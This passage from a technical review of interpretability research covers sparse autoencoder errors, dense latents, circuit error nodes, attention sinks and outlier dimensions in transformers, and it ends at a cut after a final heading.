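Attempts to shrink the error have had mixed results. Engels and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's quick choice of features with a slower search for a good combination. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on medical text alone and got better reconstructions. This fits the idea that a general dictionary uses its capacity on common patterns and leaves out specialised ones.

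More recent work looks at features that are not single directions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gurnee and others in which a model represents a running count of characters as a position along a curve. The dictionary covers this curve with many features, each of which covers a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found similar piecemeal coverage in Llama 3.1 8B with five kinds of autoencoder. This helps explain why dictionaries need so many features, but it doesn't explain the constant term, because enough short pieces can approximate a curve to any desired accuracy.

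The constant and Gurnee's ratio both led to further experiments within the year, probably in part because each was a number with a formula. Other researchers could compute the error on their own models, change the comparison, split the total into parts, and judge a new theory by whether it reduced the error. There was no such number for the neuron that Nguyen and colleagues described in 2016, which looked like both a turtle and a scuba diver. Having a formula can't be the whole reason, though, because the follow-up by Engels and colleagues also depended on hundreds of autoencoders that others had already trained and released.

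### Features that are active on most tokens

Some entries in an autoencoder's dictionary are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens, even though training penalises activity. The texts that activate these entries rarely suggest a meaning. Researchers call them dense latents, where "latent" means any dictionary entry, whether or not it matches a feature of the model.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to eliminate dense latents, which are active very often. The usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so it doesn't increase when a few are dense as long as the rest are rarely active. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which largely eliminated dense latents but slightly reduced accuracy. They weren't sure this was an improvement, because the dense latents might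 represent something real, and the new penalty might just split them into several equally obscure ones.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the autoencoder or the model. They took hidden states from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by one autoencoder's dense latents, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Almost no dense latents formed. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents formed as before. Both results held for two dictionary sizes. So the dense latents depend on something in the model's hidden states, and a penalty that suppresses them may hide it.

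Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues identified several such quantities. Some latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. This distance is relevant at every token, so there is no reason to expect it to be sparse. Others, in the last layers, raise or lower the scores of all tokens that begin with a certain letter.

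Another group has little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing one pair from the hidden state made the model's predictions more confident, but holding the scale of the final normalisation fixed made this effect much weaker. Under RMSNorm, a large value in a direction that the output matrix maps almost to zero still shrinks every token's score, which evens out the probabilities.

The oddest group of directions seems to change meaning from text to text. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one side or the other of 11 such pairs and had another language model judge which side the continuation matched. The judge answered "unclear" in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when given examples from the same passage, and in 53 to 80 per cent when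 given examples from other passages. These directions may temporarily mark the current topic, but the results would look much the same if they had an abstract meaning that nobody has recognised. If they are temporary markers, looking for one fixed meaning per direction will fail for them, as it did for neurons.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they think some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their paper's title is therefore stronger than their evidence about dense latents as a whole.

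### Error nodes in circuit graphs

The error also makes it harder to trace a computation from input to output. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influence one another and the next token. Since the transcoders are inexact, the graph also has error nodes, which supply whatever the features miss. With these nodes, the graph reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only by including computation that nobody has interpreted.

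In an 18-layer model with 10 million features, Shi and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, ran along paths made up only of features. The other 39 per cent passed through at least one error node, which represents what the features fail to capture. With an earlier kind of transcoder of the same total size, only 37 per cent of the influence ran along paths without error nodes. Some of this gain may come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances of including an error node. A second score, based on single connections, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

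These figures count paths and prompts, so they can't be compared with the share of unexplained variance, but they suggest that the unexplained part matters to the computation. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that removing the error nodes in the residual stream completely destroyed the performance of a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

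Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know whether autoencoders were useful despite their errors. They chose the task of recognising harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. They expected autoencoders to do well on the new examples, since a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

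A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the hidden state, scored above 0.999 on the new examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Classifiers based on a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data well. Classifiers using about 20 latents fit it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

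The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's copies of the hidden states. Compared with probes trained on the hidden states themselves, these scored at most 0.002 lower on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the new examples, or 0.039 lower after further training. The reconstruction error therefore contained information about harmful intent that the copies lacked. Because of this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

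*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported a parallel result. It compared the two kinds of classifier when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training set. Autoencoders did better on some datasets but worse on average in all four conditions.

Several people thought this was the wrong test. A commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool once someone has named a concept and labelled examples of it. The model's own concept may differ slightly from the human one, and an autoencoder that found the model's version would score worse on this test even though it had worked correctly. Sam Marks replied that interpretability matters most where suitable labelled data isn't available. Marks and colleagues had used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender without using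 any data labelled by gender, although Marks conceded that deleting certain words also worked well in that case. The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* called the wider loss of interest an overcorrection.

Smith and colleagues also used the latents to discover that only their harmless examples contained questions. A linear probe would have exploited this flaw in the data without their noticing. This is useful, but it requires only a rough guide to what the hidden state contains. The objections are good reasons not to give up on autoencoders for forming hypotheses, but they give less support to the original hope that the dictionary would be a complete list of the model's concepts.

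### What a low error would not prove

An autoencoder that reconstructs its input perfectly can still learn the wrong features. Suppose two features, "begins with S" and "is the word *short*", have directions at right angles, and the second never occurs without the first. A correct dictionary needs two active latents for *short*. If each direction has length one and each activation is 1, the sparsity penalty is 2. Another dictionary can represent *short* with a single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions. Its reconstruction is equally exact, but its penalty is √2, or about 1.41, so training favours it, even though its latent for S-words does not activate on *short*. Chanin and colleagues, whose analysis Shi and colleagues summarise, call this absorption and found this case in Gemma 2 2B.

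In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions and trained four kinds of autoencoder. Three of the four explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mostly the frequent ones. On real models, they froze one part of the autoencoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. It scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. However, Makelov and colleagues (2025) found that frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones at controlling a known circuit in GPT-2.

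Variance is also a poor guide to what affects the output. In another 2026 study that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and others split a model's representations of concepts into two parts. The smaller part, built from directions that make particular words more likely, held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they swapped it for the same part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remaining part had this effect in 5 per cent. Shi and colleagues know of no replication. If the result holds, an autoencoder could reproduce over 90 per cent of the variance in such a representation and still miss most of what determines the answer.

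## Why do attention heads look at tokens that carry no meaning?

Attention heads move information between a model's hidden states. In many language models, most heads give a large share of their attention weight to a token whose content is irrelevant, such as the first token of the text, whatever it is. Such a token is called an attention sink.

### The 2019 measurements

*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presented a tool for drawing attention weights. The tool showed that many heads in the smallest GPT-2 gave all their weight to the first token. Vig suspected that a head does this when the linguistic property it responds to is missing from the text, and suggested adding a null position to receive this attention. Vig did not know whether this would improve the model's predictions, but it would at least make the model easier to interpret,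 since any weight left on the first token would then relate to that token.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured the effect in the same model on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57 per cent of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads over 97 per cent. The sentences averaged about 28 tokens, so the first token would have received about 14 per cent if each token's attention had been spread equally over itself and the tokens before it. Vig and Belinkov called this null attention and left it out of the rest of their analysis.

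In BERT, the token that receives the most attention is usually SEP, which marks the end of a passage. For *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text through the model. In layers 6 to 10, over half the attention went to SEP. SEP occurs twice in an input of 128 tokens, so an equal split would have given it about 1.6 per cent. Attention to CLS was highest in the early layers, and attention to full stops and commas was highest in the late ones.

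Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to SEP is a no-op, a step in which a head changes almost nothing because its function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 87 per cent accuracy. For words that are not nouns, and so can't be objects, it mostly puts its weight on SEP. Clark and colleagues had first considered whether SEP might collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. In that case, heads working on the SEP position should spread their weight over the whole passage, but they put over 90 per cent of it on the two SEP tokens.

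To test this, they computed gradients, which measure how much the model's prediction error would change if a given attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for SEP were very small, so small changes in attention to SEP hardly affect what BERT predicts.

### How a large weight can have no effect

A token with a short value vector contributes little even at a large weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore took both factors into account. They write a head's output for token i as

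yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's final multiplication.

They measured both factors in BERT on 992 of the same Wikipedia texts. For SEP, large weights tended to go with short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, where −1 would mean that a larger weight always went with a shorter vector. The correlation was weaker for CLS (−0.34) and for full stops and commas (−0.25), and almost absent for other tokens (−0.06). Multiplying the two factors showed that SEP contributed little, contrary to what the weights alone had suggested.

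This also explains the small gradients. When the weight on token j changes, the head's output changes by that amount times f(xⱼ), so a short f(xⱼ) limits the effect on everything downstream. The two results are less independent than they seem, but together they are good evidence that attention to SEP does almost nothing in BERT. They don't explain why training would make a head attend to SEP and also make SEP's vector so short that the attention has little effect.

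### The softmax constraint

The most common answer is that softmax makes the weights add up to one even if no token is relevant. Suppose a text has a first token and nine others, all irrelevant to a certain head. If the first token scores 5 and the others score 0, the first token gets 94 per cent of the weight:

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9e⁰) = 148.4 / 157.4 ≈ 0.94

If the first token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The head can still respond when something relevant appears, as the second row of this table shows.

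| Situation | First token | Relevant token | Each irrelevant token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token scores 5, nine others score 0 | 94.3% | – | 0.6% |
| One of the nine scores 10 instead | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.005% |
| First token deleted, nine others score 0 | – | – | 11.1% |

The first token's score of 5 therefore acts as a threshold. Tokens that score well below it have almost no influence, and a token that scores well above it gets most of the weight. Deleting the first token removes the threshold, so the nine irrelevant tokens share all the weight and the head adds their average to the residual stream at about 17 times its previous strength.

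In 2023, Evan Miller proposed changing the formula so that the weights no longer have to add up to one. This "softmax off by one" has an extra 1 in the denominator:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

If all nine irrelevant tokens score −5, their weights add up to only 6 per cent, so the head is nearly off without relying on the first token. Under ordinary softmax, the weights would still add up to 100 per cent, because only differences between scores matter. Adding 1 to the denominator has the same effect as adding an imaginary token whose key and value are all zeros. The token's score is always 0, so it contributes e⁰ = 1 to the denominator and nothing to the output.

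### What happens without the first tokens

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gave the phenomenon its present name. The work began with a memory problem. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and in a long conversation these outgrow the available memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits memory use, but models break down as soon as the first tokens are gone.

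Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with room for 1,024 tokens in the store. Perplexity was 5,158 when the store kept only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their content hardly matters as long as something occupies those positions. The model probably breaks down without them because the sink held most of the weight in most heads (third row of the table above), and deleting it spreads that weight over tokens the heads had been ignoring.

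The damage varied widely between models. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 without the first tokens, 11.88 with one of them and 9.59 with four. Falcon-7B had a perplexity of only 17.90 without them and 12.12 with one, and adding more made no difference. Xiao and colleagues suggest that some models spread the sink over several tokens because their training texts started at arbitrary points, so no single token reliably came first.

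The StreamingLLM method caches the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones, and numbers them by their position in the cache rather than in the text. Perplexity stayed stable over more than four million tokens. The method was also up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window for every new token, the only alternative that gave acceptable results. It doesn't give the model a longer memory, because it discards everything between the first four tokens and the window.

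Xiao and colleagues also trained three models with 160 million parameters from scratch to see whether a purpose-built sink would work better. The table gives each model's perplexity when the store keeps different numbers of initial tokens. In the third model, every training text begins with an extra learned token, which counts as the first initial token.

| Model | None kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
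|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Softmax off by one | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learned token was enough on its own, and the model trained with it did about as well as the ordinary one on seven standard tests. The token is close to the null position that Vig had suggested four years earlier. The model using softmax off by one did less well than one would expect from the reasoning behind the method. It still relied on ordinary initial tokens and broke down completely without them.

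### Sinks as key biases

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for the conditions under which sinks form. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 per cent of its attention weight on average. By this measure, 99 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91 per cent had one on random strings of tokens.

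In that model, the first token's key and value are both unusually short. A short key normally gives a low score, but this one points in nearly the same direction as the queries of most other tokens, which more than makes up for its length. Gu and colleagues compare the first token to a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of the input. The token's key raises its attention score, but its value adds almost nothing to the head's output.

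They then trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, and changed one thing at a time. In the standard set-up, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and about 18 per cent of heads had one at the end. Sinks appeared later and were weaker with a lower learning rate, and did not appear at all with too little training data. Models therefore learn to form sinks, and do so fairly early in training.

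In the most informative experiment, Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero, and the sink moved to that key. The extra key drew more than 30 per cent of the attention weight in 73 per cent of heads, the first token did so in none, and the model predicted text as well as before. Adding a learned value without a key left the sink on the first token. When they replaced the zero with increasingly long fixed vectors, the sink moved back to the first token, where training could still produce a short value. Training therefore seems to favour whichever position can absorb weight without affecting the output.

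The extra key differs from softmax off by one only in that it is not zero. Its score can vary with the query, while an all-zero key scores 0 for every query. This may be why the learned key freed the first token completely in these models and Miller's formula did not do so in those of Xiao and colleagues, although the two groups trained different models and measured different things. OpenAI chose something in between for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. Each head has one learned number b, and its weights are

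aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

With b = 0, this is softmax-off-by-one. Training can set a different threshold for each head, but each head uses the same threshold for every query.

To test whether the constraint on the sum causes sinks, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 independently of the others. Fewer than 1 per cent of heads then had a sink, and the models predicted text slightly better. Sinks returned in 30 per cent of heads when the researchers kept the sigmoid but divided the results by their sum, so that the weights again added up to 1. Sigmoid models with a billion parameters also had no sinks. This experiment meets the strictest condition for a finding, because the researchers retrained the network with only the suspected cause changed and the anomaly disappeared.

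### Why the first token?

Xiao and colleagues argue that the first token becomes the sink because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it, which makes it the easiest one to train for that role. But changing the training data can move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second token. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every text, the sink moved to that token.

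A test with one token repeated over and over gives a clue to how a head recognises the first token, which could be any word. In Llama and Mistral models the sink disappeared, while in the largest GPT-2, 62 per cent of heads kept it. Llama and Mistral represent position only through the distance between two tokens, so when all the tokens are the same, their hidden states are too, and nothing distinguishes the first. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, so its first token always differs from the others.

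*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the smallest GPT-2 uses that vector. The feed-forward block in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with extremely large values in three of its 768 dimensions. These values are massive activations, which retraining experiments from 2026 have since separated from sinks. The matrices that compute keys in later layers give those three dimensions a large weight, and the resulting key points in much the same direction as the query bias, a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query in a head. Their dot product is large, and it raises the first token's score equally for all tokens.

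They checked each step by changing it while the model processed 300 short texts of prose, mathematics and code. The table shows the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position, taken over heads in most layers after the first three.

| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's embedding but keep its position vector | 56.1% |
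| Replace the first position vector with the second | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 25.1% |
| Ignore the three large dimensions when computing keys | 36.7% |
| Ignore three random dimensions instead | 56.3% |

The attention sink depends almost entirely on the first token's position rather than its identity. The query bias and the three dimensions also contribute, but removing either leaves a substantial sink, so the circuit has parts that Ran-Milo and colleagues did not identify.

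They compare GPT-2 with other models and conclude that no part of its circuit is necessary for sinks in general. Sinks also form in many models without a query bias and in models without feed-forward blocks, and Gu and colleagues found them in a model with no explicit information about position. Training apparently builds a sink from whatever parts a model has, so sinks may still form if a designer removes one of these parts to prevent them. The circuit explains how GPT-2 produces a sink, but Ran-Milo and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't explain what the sink is good for.

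### Over-mixing

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help the model as a whole by keeping many heads inactive, which reduces what they call over-mixing. Attention averages information across tokens, and too much averaging makes the tokens alike. As a simplified illustration, suppose each layer moved every hidden state 10 per cent of the way towards the average. After 32 layers, only about 3 per cent of the original differences between tokens would remain. If each layer moved them 1 per cent of the way, about 72 per cent would remain.

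Their mathematical argument concerns how far a small change to token i at the input can alter token j after L layers. They derive an upper limit:

effect of i on j ≤ Cᴸ · Σ ā₁ · ā₂ · … · ā_L

The sum runs over all the paths information can take from i to j, one token per layer. Each ā is the total weight that the heads give to one step of the path, plus a small term if that step stays at the same token, and C caps how much any layer can magnify a change. If the heads put most of their weight on the first token, every step between two other tokens gets a small ā, and the products shrink quickly. Because the limit grows with depth, the number of heads and the length of the text, Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models and models trained on longer texts.

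Both predictions held in their tests. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. The models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer pieces had many more, although all the models predicted text about equally well. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention weight rose from 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion.

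The evidence on model size is mixed, however. Gu and colleagues compared five families of models and found that larger models had clearly more sinks in only one, Pythia. The difference may come partly from the threshold. At 30 per cent, nearly all the heads in Llama-3-8B already count as having a sink, which leaves little room for an increase. The evidence on text length is more convincing because Barbero and colleagues controlled the training. Gu and colleagues' results also support it, since they found no sinks in models whose tokens could draw only on a small window of recent tokens.

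Barbero and colleagues also looked for over-mixing directly in Google's Gemma 7B. They changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the hidden states, with and without the special token that normally opens the text. It spread much further without the token. This fits the theory, but removing the token may do more than increase mixing. When they removed it from one of their small models that had always had such a token in training, the average prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma reacts similarly, the wider spread could be partly due to the model no longer working properly.

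One head in the first layer of Gemma supports the no-op hypothesis more directly. It puts nearly all its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the opening token otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector of the tokens involved and the opening token has the shortest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

### Gates that can close

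If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a proper switch should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

y′ = y · σ(w·x)

Here x is the current token's hidden state after normalisation, w is a list of learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid. A gate near 0 switches the output off, and a gate near 1 leaves it unchanged. Bondarenko and colleagues had tried similar gates in BERT in 2023 to remove the large activations that interfere with quantisation. Qiu and colleagues compared versions of a model with 15 billion parameters that uses about 2.5 billion of them per token, and trained each version on 400 billion tokens.

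| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One for each number in each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared between heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every token | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The most effective gates almost eliminated the sink, and they were mostly closed, with an average value of 0.12. The gate in the last row was otherwise the same as the best one, but it could not close, and the sink stayed almost as strong as without any gate. Gates therefore replace the sink by being able to reduce a head's output to nearly nothing. Gates on the value vectors and gates shared between heads each reduced attention to the first token by more than a third in Qiu and colleagues' own figures,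 although they write that these gates do not reduce it.

The table also shows that removing sinks is not the main reason gates improve a model. The gate that could not close left the sink in place but still lowered perplexity by almost half as much as the best gate. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to the extra non-linear step. Removing sinks may help more with long texts. Two smaller models, one gated and one ordinary, were almost level at 32,000 tokens. After the researchers stretched both to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long texts and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that stretching disturbs a finely adjusted pattern of scores that the sink depends on, but they have no rigorous explanation.

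### No-op or protection against mixing?

These accounts agree that a token with a high attention score and a short value vector absorbs a head's surplus attention weight. The key-bias account describes the properties of that token, the GPT-2 circuit shows one way a model can create it, and the gating experiments show that a model doesn't need such a token if it has another way to switch a head off. The over-mixing and no-op hypotheses are also compatible with each other, because a head that does nothing doesn't mix information between tokens.

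The no-op and over-mixing accounts give different reasons why training favours inactive heads. In the no-op account, a head switches off because its function doesn't apply to the current token. In the over-mixing account, a deep model benefits from having many inactive heads, whatever their functions are.

The results from models trained on short texts support the over-mixing explanation. A head that looks for an apostrophe will fail to find one more often in 128 tokens than in 2,000, so if sinks served as a no-op, heads should use them more in short texts, but those models had almost no sink. The gate experiments are better evidence for the no-op explanation. A gate that is the same for every token also reduces mixing, so it should reduce the need for a sink if over-mixing is the cause. On average this gate let through only about a third of each head's output, but it lowered attention to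 the first token by only about a fifth. The sink nearly disappeared only when each head's gate could vary from token to token. This comparison isn't decisive either, because training can offset a constant gate by enlarging the weights around it.

Ran-Milo's *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies tasks in which the right behaviour depends on a trigger. According to Ran-Milo and colleagues' summary, it proves that certain attention computations require a sink. Gemma's apostrophe head does a similar task, with the apostrophe as the trigger. The need for a sink would come from a single head's task, as the no-op hypothesis holds, and would not depend on the model's depth. This requirement can't extend to every softmax model, since the gated models of Qiu and colleagues also use softmax and have almost no sink.

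Gated models could also help decide between the two purposes, because the average gate value directly shows how inactive the heads are. If over-mixing is the main reason, gates should close further in models trained on longer texts. Qiu and colleagues trained every version they compared on texts of 4,096 tokens, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

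## Why do a few dimensions carry extreme values?

In many transformers, a few dimensions of the hidden state have extreme values for almost every token. Researchers have had to explain why a model needs such large values, and why they always appear in the same few dimensions when, in theory, no dimension of the residual stream is special. Most early explanations addressed only the size of the values.

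### The first reports

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran film reviews and Quora questions through BERT-base and collected 3.68 million hidden states. In 96.6 per cent of them, the lowest of the 768 values was in dimension 557. In RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same design, the highest value was always in dimension 588, and the lowest was in dimension 77 in 88 per cent of cases.

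In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched the model's weights instead. In the LayerNorm step that ends each BERT layer, they looked for dimensions whose learned scale and shift were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, they found dimensions 308 and 381. They then set both values to zero in all 12 layers, changing 24 of the model's more than 100 million parameters for each dimension, and measured the prediction error on Wikipedia text.

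| Dimensions set to zero | BERT-base loss | RoBERTa-base loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.99 |
| One ordinary dimension | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| The most damaging outlier | 3.33 | 5.23 |
| Two ordinary dimensions | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| Both outliers | 4.53 | 7.85 |

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so RoBERTa's perplexity rose from about 7 to 190 when one outlier was removed and to 2,600 when both were. But the models could learn to do without these dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both outliers from BERT after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), scores on nine language tests fell by 9 to 44 points. When they removed the outliers before fine-tuning, scores fell by less than 3 points. They wrote that it was not clear why the outliers emerge.

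The two groups named different dimensions for BERT-base, but their criteria agree on RoBERTa. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the work of Kovaleva and colleagues on RoBERTa and found dimensions 77 and 588. The disagreement over BERT may have arisen because the groups used different copies of the model. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that BERT-base models from two public repositories had outliers in different places. The location also changes when someone retrains the model from new random weights. Luo and colleagues found the outlier of their own RoBERTa in dimension 81, and Puccetti and colleagues found dimensions 218 and 674 in another BERT-base. The dimension's number therefore depends on the training run, but within one trained model it stays the same across inputs and most layers.

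### Similarity scores that depend on one dimension

Researchers often compare two words by the cosine similarity of their hidden states u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that in the last layer of GPT-2, almost any two words have a cosine similarity close to 1, though one would expect a value near 0 for unrelated words. This property, called anisotropy, seemed to mean that the model squeezes all its hidden states into a narrow cone.

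A single outlier dimension is enough to give two otherwise unrelated hidden states a high cosine similarity. Suppose both states have the value 50 in the same dimension and unrelated random values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the other 767. The shared dimension contributes 2,500 to the dot product, the others contribute roughly nothing, and each squared length is about 3,267. The cosine similarity is therefore about 0.77.

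In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the average similarity between word vectors by dimension and found that a few dimensions contributed most of it in four models. In layer 11 of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one dimension accounted for 99.6 per cent of the average similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for 97 per cent. Outliers also strongly affected which pairs of words looked most alike. When one dimension was removed from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarity scores explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones. Most of the anisotropy thus comes from one to five dimensions, and rescaling every dimension to the same average and spread largely corrects it. However, removing the outliers can bring little practical gain. When Luo and colleagues used BERT's similarity scores to judge whether a word has the same meaning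 in two sentences, setting the outliers to zero raised accuracy only from 67.5 to 68.4 per cent.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set single dimensions to zero and found that those that dominated similarity did not have a dominant effect on the model's predictions. The apparent conflict with Kovaleva and colleagues' results may arise because Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer at a time, near the end of the network, while Kovaleva and colleagues changed all the layers. Kovaleva's group also found that zeroing the outliers in BERT's last layer alone did little harm, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers.

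### Position or word frequency?

Luo and colleagues attributed the extreme values to the position vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to each token's embedding. BERT's vector for the first position has its lowest value in dimension 557, and nearly all of RoBERTa's position vectors have their highest value in dimension 588. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its hidden state, then scored each dimension by multiplying its value by the classifier's weight. The outliers scored highest, but this score favours dimensions with large values. The classifier also had no constant term, so it could have used a dimension that is large for every token in place of one.

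They also trained RoBERTa twice from scratch, with and without position vectors. The model without them had no outlier dimensions, but its perplexity was 354, against 4.3 for the other, because a BERT-style model without position vectors can't tell what order the words are in. This is weak evidence that position vectors cause outliers, since a model that has learned so much less may lack them for many reasons.

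The same test works better on a GPT-style model, which can infer order from the causal mask. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 with and without position vectors. Perplexity was 26.9 with them and 27.4 without. The kurtosis of the hidden states was 264 with them and 283 without, far above the value of 3 for a normal distribution. Outliers therefore don't require position vectors, though a model may still use some outliers to represent position.

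Puccetti and colleagues proposed instead that word frequency causes the extreme values. In BERT, the size of a token's value in the outlier dimensions correlated with how often the token occurs in the training text. When they removed the outliers, the model predicted common words more often and rare words less often. To test whether frequency was the cause, they trained a smaller model, BERT-medium, on three versions of the same text and measured how accurately it judged whether one sentence follows from another.

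| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| SEP token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| SEP token only once every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| SEP after every sentence, half of the common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

In the third version, where word frequencies were more even, removing an outlier did little damage. This is better evidence than the RoBERTa experiment, since the full model was only about 3 points worse than the others. But the random replacements disrupted grammar as well as word frequencies, and Puccetti and colleagues accept that a weaker model might rely less on its outliers. They also conclude that the very frequent SEP token is part of the cause. The second row fits this conclusion poorly. With about a tenth as many SEP tokens, the model had one damaging outlier instead of two, but removing it lowered performance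 by 32 points instead of 13.

Other kinds of data give mixed support to the idea that skewed word frequencies cause the outliers. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a model of protein sequences or a model of speech, both of which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. They did find outliers in an image model, whose accuracy at sorting pictures into 100 classes fell from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent without two of its dimensions. Image patches don't come from a vocabulary, so a skewed distribution of words can't be the general explanation.

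### An obstacle to quantisation

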